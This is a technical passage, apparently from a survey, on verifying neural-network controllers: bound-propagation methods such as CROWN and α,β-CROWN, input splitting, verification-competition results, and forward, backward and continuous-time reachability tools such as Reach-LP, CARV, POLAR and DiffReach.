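Intervals gain less from the same split. They give [−1, 0.5] and [−0.5, 1], whose union is still [−1, 1], because they treat the state and the command as unrelated. With pieces of width w, the half-width is 0.5 + 0.5w, so intervals need 100 pieces to reach 0.51, whereas CROWN is exact with two.

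Input splitting has practical advantages for control. Each piece is still a box, so it needs no multipliers, and a smaller box tightens the relaxation of every neuron, sine and product in the graph. A neuron split removes the relaxation of only one neuron.

The main drawback is the number of boxes. If the verifier splits each of n state variables into m pieces, it needs mⁿ boxes. With ten pieces each, two variables need 100 boxes, six need a million and twelve need a trillion. Li and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN can process tens of thousands of boxes simultaneously on a GPU, which makes two or six variables practical, but not twelve. Tighter bounds reduce m, so they matter more as n grows.

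The number of subproblems created by neuron splitting depends on the number of unstable neurons, not the number of inputs. N unstable neurons can produce up to 2ᴺ subproblems. Neuron splitting therefore suits image classifiers, where halving the range of each of 3,072 pixel values just once would produce 2³⁰⁷² boxes. Input splitting is better suited to a controller with six state variables as inputs and several hundred neurons.

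The case for splitting the input is stronger over longer horizons, because each step adds neurons but no new starting variables. Ten steps of a 300-neuron controller, for example, involve 3,000 neurons. Entesari and Fazlyab (2022), in *Automated Reachability Analysis of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Adaptive Polytopes*, chain the steps of a closed loop into one deep network whose only input is the starting state, and they split the box of starting states. To find how far the system can move in a given direction, their algorithm keeps a lower and an upper bound on the answer, discards boxes that cannot contain the maximum, and stops when the two bounds are close enough. Noise reduces the advantage of splitting the input, because the disturbance at each step is another input that may need splitting.

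Their construction can also add relaxation error. To get an ordinary layered network, they write the plant's copy of the state as ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which needs a relaxation whenever the state's range includes zero. A computation graph would pass the state through exactly. Splitting the starting box reduces this error along with the others.

### Which side to split

A simple rule halves the longest side of the box. Li and colleagues usually prefer a rule that uses the linear lower bound a·x + b from the last bounding pass. For a box with sides [lᵢ, uᵢ], it splits the dimension with the largest

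|aᵢ|(uᵢ − lᵢ).

The product of |a_i| and the length of side i is the amount by which the linear bound changes from one end of that side to the other. If the verifier halves the side, the minimum of the same linear function rises by half the product on one half of the box and stays the same on the other. Suppose the bound has slopes a = (0.1, 3) and the sides have lengths 2 and 0.5. The products are 0.2 and 1.5, so the rule splits the second side, although it is shorter.

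The score leaves out how much the relaxations themselves will improve, so the rule can choose a poor variable to split. In the scalar loop with k = 1, the best slope makes the coefficient of x exactly zero. Splitting x at 0 would make the bound exact, but the score for x is zero, so the rule would instead choose any other variable with a nonzero coefficient. Li and colleagues also note that their preferred rule does not guarantee an improvement.

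### The α,β-CROWN pipeline

α,β-CROWN combines these methods and runs the cheapest first. It starts with a search for a counterexample. From a large batch of candidate inputs, it repeatedly follows the gradient toward a violation and moves any candidate that leaves the box back into it, a procedure known as projected gradient descent. If it finds a violation, the tool stops there.

If the counterexample search finds nothing, the tool makes one bounding pass over the whole box. If that pass doesn't prove the property, the tool starts branch and bound from the inner ranges the pass computed. On control problems it usually splits the input. It keeps a list of undecided boxes, bounds a batch of them in parallel, removes those it can prove and halves the others. It also repeats the counterexample search inside the smaller boxes, where violations may be easier to find. The run ends when the tool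 finds a proof or a counterexample, or reaches the time limit. For small networks, the tool can also call an exact solver for problems that mix continuous and yes-or-no variables.

Many requirements combine several inequalities. For example, a drone avoids a rectangular obstacle if it stays left of, right of, above or below it. For such an "or" condition, the tool bounds all four margins together and accepts a box once one margin is positive throughout the box. Splitting helps even when every bound is exact, because some starting states in a box may lead past the left side of the obstacle and others past the right. For an "and" condition, the tool must prove each part separately.

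Splitting the input can go on forever when a property holds with no margin. For example, a Lyapunov function's change is exactly zero at the system's resting point, so every box around that point, however small, stays undecided. Li and colleagues address this by allowing a small tolerance in the condition.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) describes an addition called Clip-and-Verify, which discards part of a box before any further split. In the scalar loop with k = 0.5, suppose the requirement is x⁺ < 0.8 and α is fixed at 0. The bound 0.75x + 0.25 already proves the requirement for every x below 0.733, so only [0.733, 1] remains. Both neurons are stable on that piece, and the next bound is exact. The tool's developers report that clipping cut both the problem size and the running time by more than half when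 they verified neural Lyapunov functions.

### Competition results

VNN-COMP has compared verifiers every year since 2020. The organisers run each tool on cloud machines of equal cost, and whoever proposes a benchmark sets the time limit for each of its properties. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, an undecided property earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150. The organisers then scale each benchmark's points so that the best tool scores 100.

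In 2025 α,β-CROWN won the main track of 16 benchmarks with 1,566.9 points, ahead of NeuralSAT with 1,430.2 and PyRAT with 1,228.4. The organisers also computed scores with a tolerance of one millionth for checking counterexamples, because rounding differs between machines. With this tolerance, α,β-CROWN had the best result on every benchmark, for the full 1,600 points.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for thirteen tools on 24 benchmarks in the main track. α,β-CROWN won again with 2,344.0 points, settling 3,164 of 3,373 properties. Vibecheck came a close second with 2,278.6 points and 3,108 properties. Its developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool. Like α,β-CROWN, it combines optimised slopes with branch and bound on a GPU.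 PyRAT followed with 1,813.6 points and NeuralSAT with 1,725.5.

Four of the main-track benchmarks bear directly on control:

- ACAS Xu contains networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision.
- linearizenn compares a controller for taxiing aircraft with linear approximations of it.
- cersyve asks whether a learned safety certificate defines an invariant set that respects the system's constraints.
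- lsnc_relu asks whether a learned Lyapunov function falls along the motion of a drone model.

The table shows how many properties each tool proved, not counting counterexamples. SuperSimple is a deliberately basic entry that searches for counterexamples and then runs CROWN and α-CROWN without splitting.

| Benchmark | Inputs | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT | SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
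| ACAS Xu | 5 | 139 | 139 | 139 | 54 |
| linearizenn | 4 | 59 | 59 | 59 | 14 |
| cersyve | 2–6 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| lsnc_relu | 6 | 68 | 68 | 0 | 0 |

α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck also found counterexamples to all the remaining properties in these four sets. ACAS Xu properties originally took between seconds and days, and some runs never finished. α,β-CROWN now settles many of them in about two seconds. The gap between the last column and the others suggests how much splitting contributes, especially for certificates that must hold over a large region of the state space.

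The lsnc_relu result needs careful interpretation because the α,β-CROWN team proposed the benchmark and trained its controller with a method that already splits boxes, so the network was built to be verifiable. The network also has only 275 parameters. However, Vibecheck's equal score shows that the result does not depend on one team's software.

Another benchmark, relusplitter, makes networks harder to verify without changing what they compute, by turning stable neurons into unstable ones. The two leading tools still settled all 120 of its properties, while PyRAT settled 94 and SuperSimple settled 52.

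A smaller second track included 50 properties about adaptive cruise control. α,β-CROWN proved 34 of them, while PyRAT and Vibecheck each reported counterexamples to 17. Since 34 and 17 add up to 51, at least one property was both proved and reported to have a counterexample. The scoring rules allow this, because a counterexample that misses a violation by no more than 0.0001 earns full points without overturning a proof.

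Each of the four control benchmarks in the table covers only one pass through a network or one step of a closed loop, so none of them tests how looseness in the bounds builds up when a verifier analyzes the loop over many steps.

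## Computing reachable sets step by step in discrete time

The simplest way to cover a whole horizon is to repeat a one-step calculation. The verifier bounds the states that the closed loop can reach from the start set in one step, then uses that bound as the start set for the next step, until it reaches the end of the horizon. The result is sound because if a set contains every possible state at step t, the bound computed from it contains every possible state at step t + 1. However, looseness in the bound at one step carries over into the next.

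In the scalar loop with k = 0.5, interval arithmetic multiplies the set's half-width by 1.5 at every step. After five steps, the computed half-width is 1.5⁵ ≈ 7.6, while the true half-width is 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03. CROWN, applied to the plant and controller together, multiplies the half-width by 1 − 0.5α, where α is the slope of each neuron's linear lower bound.

| Method | Factor per step | Half-width after 5 steps | After 20 steps |
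|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 1.5 | 7.6 | 3,325 |
| CROWN, α = 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CROWN, α = 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.003 |
| CROWN, α = 1 (exact) | 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.000001 |

With α = 0.5, the bound is 7.6 times too wide after five steps, and this ratio keeps growing. This is harmless for an avoid requirement because the bound itself shrinks towards zero. Over a long horizon, the outcome depends on whether the computed factor stays below 1, so that the controller's corrections outweigh the error added at each step.

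### Reach-LP and Reach-SDP

In 2021 Everett and colleagues built a method called Reach-LP on this procedure. It handles plants of the form x⁺ = Ax + Bu + c, where A and B are known matrices and c is a known constant, and it bounds how far the next state can extend in each of several chosen directions. For one direction a, the calculation has three parts:

1. CROWN encloses each command between two linear functions of the current state, valid over the current set.
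2. To maximise a·x⁺, the method picks one of the two functions for each command by the sign of its coefficient in a·B, as CROWN does for neurons.
3. The result is a linear function of x, which the method maximises over the current set.

If the current set is a polytope (a flat-sided convex region), the last part is a linear program. If the set is a box, a formula gives the answer directly. On a drone model with six state variables, the formula cut the computing time from 2.4 seconds to 0.11 seconds without changing the bounds.

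The main competing method was Reach-SDP, which Hu and colleagues had published in 2020. It uses semidefinite programming, a form of optimisation over matrices. The equation h = ReLU(z) holds exactly when h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h² = hz. A semidefinite relaxation treats each product, such as h² or hz, as a new variable and requires the matrix of all these products to have no negative eigenvalues. This keeps some of the relationships between neurons that are lost when a pair of lines bounds each neuron separately, but large semidefinite programs take a long time to solve.

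Everett and colleagues compared the methods on a double integrator, a mass on a line whose state is its position and speed. The controller had two hidden layers of five neurons, and the horizon was five steps. They measured error as the area of the computed set divided by the area of the smallest box around simulated states, minus 1.

| Method | Time (s) | Error |
|---|---|---|
| CROWN for the controller, then the plant | 0.023 | 654,556 |
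| Simulation-guided intervals, then the plant | 0.888 | 70,218 |
| Reach-LP | 0.017 | 1,590 |
| Reach-LP, start set in 16 pieces | 0.263 | 34 |
| Reach-SDP | 42.57 | 207 |
| Reach-SDP, start set in 16 pieces | 670.26 | 12 |

The methods in the first and third rows use the same bounds on the network, but the first passes only a range of commands to the plant, which makes its error about 400 times larger and saves no time. Splitting also helps considerably. With 16 pieces, Reach-LP had about a sixth of the error of unsplit Reach-SDP and ran 160 times faster. Reach-SDP with splitting was the tightest, but it took eleven minutes on a problem with two state variables.

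The advantage of linear relaxation grew with network depth. For a network with ten hidden layers, Reach-SDP took more than 800 seconds and Reach-LP took less than 0.75. Reach-LP also bounded all 270 state variables of a model of part of the International Space Station in about 25 seconds. The conference version, *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Everett, Habibi and How, 2021), had reported a more modest improvement over Reach-SDP, with a tenfold reduction in looseness in half the time.

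Both methods are now mainly of historical interest. Reach-LP depends on a linear plant. For an oscillator with a cubic term, Everett and colleagues had to add a semidefinite relaxation of the plant, and the bounds were noticeably looser. They also described how error builds up over many steps as an open problem and suggested computing several steps at once.

### The wrapping effect

Looseness can build up even when every one-step bound is the tightest the chosen shape allows. For example, a plant might rotate its two-variable state by 45° about the origin at each step, starting from the square [−1, 1] × [−1, 1]. After one step, the true set is the same square with its corners on the axes, √2 from the origin, so the smallest upright box around it is [−√2, √2] × [−√2, √2]. The verifier then rotates this larger box and encloses the result in a new box, which is wider by another factor of √2.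 After eight steps, the true set has made a full turn and is the original square again, but the computed box has sides 16 times as long and 256 times the area.

This is the wrapping effect, which Entesari and Fazlyab distinguish from relaxation error. The wrapping effect comes from a mismatch between the template shape and the true set, while relaxation error comes from the way the verifier passes a set through the network. Choosing better slopes for the relaxations would not reduce the error in the turning-square example, because it has no neurons to relax.

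Splitting the start set tightens the bound only slowly. If the verifier cuts the square into m × m pieces, each piece's box still grows 16-fold, and together the boxes extend to 1 + 15/m, while the true set extends to 1. The verifier needs 225 pieces to bring the final width down to twice the true width and 22,500 to bring it within 10 percent.

### Choosing a shape for the sets

A shape that can rotate with the true set avoids the problem, but every more complex shape is harder to store, pass through a network, or check.

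| Shape | How it describes a set | Turning square | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | A range for each variable | Grows by √2 a step | Two bounds per variable |
| Polytope with fixed faces | How far the set extends in chosen directions | Exact with eight faces, 45° apart | One optimisation per face |
| Zonotope | A centre plus vectors, each scaled by a number between −1 and 1 | Exact | New vectors for each relaxed operation |
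| Star set | A centre plus vectors whose scaling numbers satisfy given linear inequalities | Exact | Linear programs, and many sets if the verifier splits neurons |

Zonotopes suit linear motion because turning or stretching one only requires multiplying its centre and vectors by a matrix. But they are always symmetric about their centre, and a ReLU can cut one side off a symmetric set. In *Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems Based on Constrained Zonotopes*, Zhang and Xu (2022) add linear equations between the scaling numbers, so the sets no longer have to be symmetric. For linear plants, their method can compute either the exact reachable sets or bounds that take less computation, and then uses linear programs to check whether the sets miss the unsafe region.

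In a hybrid zonotope, some of the scaling numbers can only be −1 or 1, which lets one description cover many separate pieces. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) applies hybrid zonotopes to controllers with internal memory. The size of the final description is the sum of the sizes needed for the loop's behaviour and for the starting set, rather than their product. A solver still has to work through the choices between −1 and 1 when it checks the set.

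The difficulty with polytopes is choosing the faces. Everett and colleagues found that the sets got tighter with eight faces than with four, and tighter still with 35, while computing time grew in proportion to the number of faces. Entesari and Fazlyab's method chooses the face directions automatically at each step. If a linear layer maps x to y = Wx and W has an inverse, a set with Cx ≤ d becomes one with CW⁻¹y ≤ d. The rows of CW⁻¹ therefore give the right face directions for the new set, and they describe the turning square exactly at any angle. When W has no inverse, the method uses the closest substitute, the pseudoinverse, as a rule of thumb. A poor choice of directions makes the bound looser, but it remains sound.

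### Treating the whole horizon as one function

A verifier can also chain the steps into one function, as Entesari and Fazlyab do, and bound the state at step T without computing a set for each intermediate step. Rober and How (2024), in *Constraint-Aware Refinement for Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Loops*, call such bounds symbolic and the stepwise ones concrete, terms that *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025) traces to Sidrane and colleagues. For the turning square, the matrices for eight successive turns multiply to the identity, so the bound at step eight is the original square.

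How much joining the steps tightens the bounds depends on what made them loose. In the scalar loop with α = 0, one step gives x(1) ≤ 0.75x(0) + 0.25. Applying the same bound to the next step and substituting gives x(2) ≤ 0.5625x(0) + 0.4375, whose maximum on [−1, 1] is still 1. With only one variable, there is no wrapping effect to reduce, and joining the steps does not correct a badly chosen slope. Chen, Preciado and Fazlyab called this approach one-shot analysis and derived conditions under which it gives tighter bounds.

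Bounding each of 52 steps directly from the start takes more computation and memory than the stepwise method. It requires passing backward through 1 + 2 + … + 52 = 1,378 copies of the loop, compared with 52. The relaxations also still need a range for every neuron at every step. Verifiers often take these ranges from a stepwise pass, which reintroduces some of that method's looseness.

A compromise is to take mostly single steps and an occasional long one. Sidrane and colleagues fixed the schedule in advance. Rober and How's method, CARV, uses the safety requirement to choose when to take long steps, since a loose set is acceptable if it is far from any obstacle. CARV proceeds one step at a time until a set touches the unsafe region. It then recomputes that set directly from an earlier one, going back at most a fixed number of steps and preferring earlier sets that it has already tightened.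 If the new set still touches the unsafe region, CARV rebuilds a chain of long steps from the start. It reports failure only if the overlap remains after that.

They tested it on a double integrator over 30 steps and on a wheeled robot that had to pass two round obstacles in 52 steps. In *Practical Techniques for Reachability-Based Safety Verification of Real-World Neural Feedback Loops*, Rober (2025) added a drone with six state variables.

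| Method | Double integrator | Wheeled robot | Drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting the start set | 20.8 s | 540 s | Not proved |
| Whole horizon at once | 29.4 s | Out of memory | Not proved |
| Fixed schedule of long and short steps | Not proved (1.8 s) | Not proved (9.7 s) | Not proved (35.4 s) |
| CARV | 3.1 s | 9.3 s | 32.5 s |

Rober and How found by trial and error that the robot's start set had to be split into 6 × 6 × 18 pieces, and this splitting used all 32 gigabytes of memory. The fixed schedule took about as long as CARV on the robot and the drone but did not prove either one safe, so where the tightening happens matters more here than how much is done.

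### Tools in 2026

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) has the strongest recent comparison in discrete time, though it no longer includes Reach-LP or Reach-SDP. The paper's tool, CLIPPER, puts the controller and a nonlinear plant into one graph. By default, it bounds the reachable set with boxes, one step at a time. Where a check fails, it switches to linear bounds over the whole horizon.

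CLIPPER can also split the state at an intermediate step, for example by treating runs with a positive heading at step 15 separately from the rest. With 96 pieces in both cases, this made the final sets 1.4 and 1.7 times smaller on two benchmarks than splitting only the start set, but took 15 to 25 percent longer. For the plant, CLIPPER uses values on a grid to bound a term such as speed times the cosine of the heading as a single function. Breaking the term into a cosine and a product, as auto_LiRPA does, gave sets 3.3 times smaller in one test but took seven times as long.

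The comparison used 12 problems from a 2025 competition for neural-network control systems. CLIPPER computed usable reachable sets for ten of them, compared with eight for CORA, a long-established reachability tool based on zonotopes, and seven for immrax, which uses intervals. No tool computed usable sets for the other two problems, a drone with 12 state variables over 50 steps and a spacecraft docking. The requirement holds in eight of the 12 problems, and CLIPPER proved that it holds in six of those.

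CLIPPER was usually the fastest. It took half a second on an adaptive cruise control problem that took CORA a minute. CORA did better on vehicles that turn. On a unicycle model, it took 13 seconds while CLIPPER took 79, and CORA's sets were tighter. Akinwande and colleagues think the wrapping effect is the likely reason, because CLIPPER reports each set as a box aligned with the coordinate axes and has to split more to make up for it.

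The comparison replaced each of its 12 continuous-time plants with a discrete-time approximation. A proof about the approximation does not cover what happens between steps, so methods for continuous-time plants use other tools, such as Taylor models.

### Working backward from the unsafe set

Forward analysis checks safety from one start set. Backward analysis starts from the unsafe set and computes the earlier states that can lead into it. The result applies to any start set, and an operator could check the machine's current state against it before switching the controller on.

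When the target is unsafe, the verifier needs an outer approximation that contains every state leading to it, because omitting a state could mean missing an accident. When the target is a goal, the verifier needs an inner approximation that contains only states certain to reach it. If the system is noisy, the outer set must include every state that could reach the target under some permitted noise, while the inner set may include only states that reach it under all permitted noise.

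For many classical systems, computing reachable sets backward in time takes only a change of variables. This fails for a network because different inputs can produce the same output. If a ReLU returns 0, its input could have been zero or any negative number, so the set of possible inputs is unbounded. Many weight matrices also have no inverse. Everett and colleagues avoid inverting the network by first ignoring it and finding a box that contains every state from which some permitted command leads to the target. They then run CROWN forward over that box and keep the states that reach the target under every command within CROWN's bounds, which gives an inner set.

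The size of the region over which the verifier relaxes the network matters a great deal. Suppose the scalar loop with k = 0.5 operates in [−4, 4] and the target is [1.2, 2]. Since x⁺ = 0.5x, the states that lead to it are exactly [2.4, 4]. Over the whole operating range, CROWN with α = 1 gives

0.25x − 1 ≤ x⁺ ≤ 0.25x + 1.

The upper bound reaches 1.2 only if x ≥ 0.8, so the outer set is [0.8, 4]. The lower bound never reaches 1.2 in the operating range, so the inner set is empty. The outer set overlaps the start set [−1, 1], so this pass proves nothing. But no state outside [0.8, 4] can lead to the target, so the verifier can run CROWN again on that smaller range. Both neurons are stable there, and the second pass returns exactly [2.4, 4], which does not overlap the start set.

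Everett, Bunel and Omidshafiei introduced this repeated narrowing for linear plants in a method called DRIP. In *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) extended it to nonlinear plants, replacing CROWN with mixed-integer programs, which combine continuous and yes-or-no variables. Over five backward steps, FABRIC's outer sets were more than 40 times smaller than those of the earlier method HyBReach-MILP on a car model with four state variables, and more than 2,900 times smaller on an aircraft-attitude model with six. FABRIC was also faster on both models, but HyBReach-MILP often hit its time limit, which loosened its sets.

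Inner sets remain harder to compute than outer sets. The best-performing method for inner sets samples states from the outer set, keeps those that reach the goal in a forward check, and fits a box among them. A forward analysis must then confirm that the whole box reaches the goal. On the attitude model, this took about an hour and a half.

To prove that a system avoids a region, the verifier can also combine the two directions, computing sets forward for most of the horizon and backward from the unsafe set for the last few steps. The proof succeeds if no forward set intersects the unsafe set and the last forward set intersects none of the backward sets. For the largest controller of the car model, this cut the avoid check from 2,928 seconds to 409. On an easy benchmark, it took about three times as long as forward analysis alone. On the attitude model, proving both the reach and avoid requirements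 this way took up to twice as long as a single forward run, which checks both.

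## Computing reachable sets for continuous motion

A discrete-time model leaves out the motion between updates, and it can also be wrong at the update times. Forward Euler, a common rule for building such models, assumes that the plant keeps its current rate of change for the whole step. An example is the plant ẋ = −x + u, where ẋ is the rate at which x changes, with the scalar controller and k = 0.5. From x = 1 the command is −0.5, so the state starts falling at 1.5 per second, and an Euler step of 0.2 seconds ends at 0.7. The true state after 0.2 seconds is 0.728, because the fall slows as x shrinks. If the Euler model were used to prove that the next state from the start set [−1, 1] lies in [−0.7, 0.7], the result would not hold for the plant.

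### Holding the command

Under a zero-order hold, a controller keeps each command constant until its next reading, δ seconds later. The verifier can treat the held command u as an extra state variable with u̇ = 0. At each reading, it bounds the network's command over the current set of states. Between readings, it encloses the plant's motion, usually in several shorter steps of length h. Together these enclosures form a flowpipe, a tube that contains every trajectory at every moment up to the horizon.

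To prove that the system avoids an unsafe set, the verifier must show that no part of the tube intersects that set. If the system only has to be in the goal at a fixed time, the verifier can evaluate the tube at that instant, which gives a smaller set than the tube's last segment.

Holding the command constant between updates can determine whether a controller meets its requirement. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark in which a pendulum's angle must stay between 0 and 1 radian from 0.5 to 1 second after the start. Three tools proved this for a controller that updates its command every 0.05 seconds. A fourth, immrax, assumes that the network reacts continuously, and under that assumption a simulation from one corner of the set of starting states violated the requirement.

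### Taylor models

A Taylor model of a function g consists of a polynomial p and an interval I such that g(x) lies in p(x) + I for every x in a given box. For θ between −0.5 and 0.5, one Taylor model of sin θ is θ + [−0.021, 0.021]. Using the cubic polynomial θ − θ³/6 narrows the interval to [−0.0003, 0.0003].

Taylor models support the operations needed to follow a differential equation. To add two of them, the verifier adds their polynomials and their intervals. Multiplication can produce terms above the chosen degree, so the verifier bounds those terms over the box and adds their range to the interval. The verifier can also integrate a Taylor model over time.

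For a closed loop, the polynomial's variables are the starting state and the time. The Taylor model therefore encloses the motion from each starting state separately, whereas a box only gives the range of all the end states together. The drawback is the number of terms, since a full cubic polynomial in 12 state variables and time has 560 terms for each state variable.

### One step of the enclosure

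Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, describe the standard procedure, which their engine DiffReach takes from Flow*, an older tool for differential equations. It starts by writing the equation as an integral:

x(τ) = x₀ + ∫₀^τ f(x(s), u) ds.

Picard iteration inserts a guess for the motion on the right and reads off a better guess on the left. For ẋ = −x + u, the first guess is that the state stays at x₀. The integrand is then the constant u − x₀, which gives

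p(τ) = x₀ + (u − x₀)τ.

This is the Euler line, and so far nothing bounds its error. The verifier now guesses an error interval [−ε, ε] and inserts the whole band p + [−ε, ε] on the right. The result is

p(τ) − (u − x₀)τ²/2 + τ·[−ε, ε].

Let x₀ lie in [−1, 1], u in [−0.5, 0.5] and τ in [0, 0.2]. Then |u − x₀| is at most 1.5, so the middle term is at most 0.03 in magnitude and the last at most 0.2ε. The new band has half-width 0.03 + 0.2ε around the same polynomial, and we test whether it fits inside the old band.

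| Guess for ε | New half-width | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.032 | Does not fit, so the verifier enlarges the guess |
| 0.05 | 0.04 | Fits, so the band contains the true motion |
| 0.04 | 0.038 | Fits, and the band is tighter |
| 0.038 | 0.0376 | Fits, and further rounds approach 0.0375 |

The test is a proof because of a fixed-point theorem. If the integral formula maps every motion in the band to a motion in the band, then some motion in the band satisfies the formula and therefore solves the differential equation. When f has a finite Lipschitz constant, there is only one solution from each start, so the true motion is the one in the band. In this example, the line's actual error is 0.028, below the proved bound of 0.0375.

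The polynomial needs no proof, since a poor one only requires a wider interval. A second Picard round adds the term −(u − x₀)τ²/2 to the polynomial and cuts the proved error bound to 0.0025. Shorter steps also reduce the error, while long steps can make the test impossible to pass. For example, with the straight line and h = 1, the new half-width is 0.75 + ε, which exceeds ε for every guess.

### What the network passes to the plant

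After one period of 0.2 seconds, the enclosure of the next state is 0.8x₀ + 0.2u ± 0.0375. Its width depends on what the verifier keeps about u. Suppose the verifier starts again from a box at each reading.

| Information about the command | Half-width after one period | After ten periods |
|---|---|---|
| Interval: u in [−0.5, 0.5] | 0.94 | 0.52 |
| CROWN with α = 0: u in −0.25x₀ + [−0.25, 0.25] | 0.84 | 0.17 |
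| Exact function: u = −0.5x₀ | 0.74 | 0.048 |
| True reachable set | 0.73 | 0.042 |

As in discrete time, passing only an interval for the command discards its dependence on the state, and after ten periods the computed set is 12 times too wide. CROWN's linear bounds keep part of that dependence and produce a set a third as wide.

*POLAR* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2021) keeps the dependence by passing Taylor models through the network one layer at a time. ReLU has no derivative at zero, which a Taylor expansion needs, so POLAR can instead use a Bernstein polynomial, a weighted average of the function's values at evenly spaced points. Because ReLU is convex, this polynomial never falls below it. The gap is largest at zero, so evaluating the polynomial there gives the error interval. On [−1, 1] the quadratic version is ((z + 1)/2)², with a gap of 0.25. Shifting it down by half the gap gives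 a Taylor model with an error of ±0.125, compared with ±0.25 for the straight-line version.

POLAR also stores the error interval together with the matrices that later layers apply to it, and multiplies them out at the end. This avoids the wrapping effect that would come from turning the interval into a box after every layer. In one test on a drone with 12 state variables, this cut the width of the altitude's error interval after 50 control steps from 0.0018 to 0.00022 and shortened the computation. For the largest start set that Huang and colleagues tried, only both techniques together reached the end of the horizon. *POLAR-Express* (2023) processes each layer's neurons in parallel and was faster and tighter than six other tools in its own comparison.

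CROWN-Reach uses CROWN or α-CROWN for the network and Flow* for the plant. According to the description its developers wrote for Sasaki and colleagues, it combines the plant's Taylor models symbolically with CROWN's linear bounds. The developers have not yet published a paper on the algorithm.

DiffReach joins the two through the observation that a linear Taylor model is a pair of parallel linear bounds. CROWN's lower and upper bounds usually have different slopes, so DiffReach forces them to share one. It also has to feed CROWN a set that is not a box, and does this in three steps:

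1. It writes the network's input as x = c + Az + r, where z ranges over a box and r over the current error interval.
2. It treats the network as a function of z and r, both of which have box-shaped ranges, and runs CROWN on it.
3. It keeps the linear terms in z and replaces the terms in r by their range.

The output is again a linear Taylor model in z, which the plant computation can use directly. Shen and Chou chose CROWN because passing linear Taylor models forward through the layers gives looser bounds, and polynomials of higher degree are awkward on a GPU. For the plant, they allow only linear terms and products of a linear term with time, so the number of coefficients grows with the square of the number of states, and every array has a fixed size. But the enclosure loses most of the curvature that POLAR can keep.

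Shen and Chou write that POLAR and CROWN-Reach typically pass only intervals between network and plant, but the developers of both tools describe them differently. POLAR carries polynomials through every layer of the network. For CROWN-Reach, the disagreement may be about how the network's input is handled. A tool can enclose its Taylor model in a box before running CROWN, then substitute the Taylor model into the resulting linear bounds. This loses correlations between the network's inputs but keeps the command's linear dependence on the state. DiffReach's clearer advantages are that it runs in large batches on a GPU and is differentiable from start to finish, which training requires.

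### How DiffReach performs

Shen and Chou tested DiffReach on one consumer graphics card, an RTX 4090. In discrete time, they compared it with CROWN on a randomly initialised network model of a plant, for 128 start sets and ten steps. DiffReach was about 100 times faster, with only slightly looser sets. Some of the speed-up probably comes from the choice of method, because the CROWN baseline bounded the steps jointly, which takes more computation than bounding them one at a time, as DiffReach does.

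In continuous time, the baseline was immrax, run with interval methods on the standard equations for a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. Immrax was slightly faster, but its sets were much larger, and up to 95 percent of them were infinite because of numerical overflow. Splitting each start set into 64 pieces still left the bounds very loose. These results are for immrax's interval mode, and its developers have since added a polytope-based method, which they used for several of the competition problems below.

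Splitting added little computing time in DiffReach. In one test, using eight pieces cut the volume of the sets from 91.9 to 27.6 and raised the time from 2.1 to 4.8 milliseconds. Twenty rounds of gradient-based refinement cut the volume to 18.2 but took 108 milliseconds.

The largest test was a swarm of six quadrotors with 72 state variables, in which a spring-like force pulls each drone toward the centre of the swarm. Over 100 steps of 0.02 seconds, the computed sets were on average 1.37 times as wide in the position variables as the sets from 100,000 simulated runs. Simulated runs can only underestimate the true width, so the computed sets were on average at most 1.37 times as wide as the true ones. The computation took 0.20 seconds, compared with 0.14 for a single drone. On a ten-joint arm with 40 state variables, the computed sets for the tip's position were 1.8 and 2.0 times as wide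 as the sampled ones in the two directions. With 512 pieces, these ratios fell to 1.5 and 1.4.

Long horizons remain difficult. For a neural controller flying a quadrotor, the computed set's median volume was 1.9 times the sampled volume at the original horizon and 18.6 times at five times that horizon. Splitting the start set into eight pieces along the three orientation angles reduced the 18.6 to 6.2. These medians exclude runs whose computed set became infinite, which were 42 percent of runs without splitting and 24 percent with it. A learned discrete-time model of the quadrotor was much easier, with a ratio of 1.9 at the longest horizon. DiffReach's training and planning experiments, covered in later sections, depend on limiting this growth.

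### Other tools by method

The tools differ in how they represent sets in the network and the plant, and in how much of the dependence between those sets they preserve.

| Tool | Network | Plant |
|---|---|---|
| Verisig | Rewrites a sigmoid network as a hybrid system | Existing tools for hybrid systems |
| NNV | Star sets | Zonotopes, through CORA |
| CORA | Polynomial zonotopes | Its own set-based methods |
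| JuliaReach | Zonotopes | Taylor models |
| immrax | CROWN | Intervals, or polytopes around a central trajectory |
| CROWN-Reach | CROWN and α-CROWN | Taylor models, through Flow* |
| POLAR | Taylor models, layer by layer | Taylor models |
| DiffReach | CROWN with parallel bounds | Linear Taylor models with limited curvature |

Verisig can translate a sigmoid network into a hybrid system, which mixes continuous motion with sudden switches, because the sigmoid function satisfies a simple differential equation. However, this method only scales to very small networks. Its successor, Verisig 2.0, passes Taylor models through the layers as POLAR does, but it cannot handle ReLU because it lacks POLAR's Bernstein polynomials and stored error intervals. Polynomial zonotopes allow products of the scaling numbers, which lets the sets bend and makes them close relatives of Taylor models. In *Verification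 of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes*, Trapiello, Combastel and Zolghadri (2023) name the scaling numbers so that the sets for different parts of the loop can share them.

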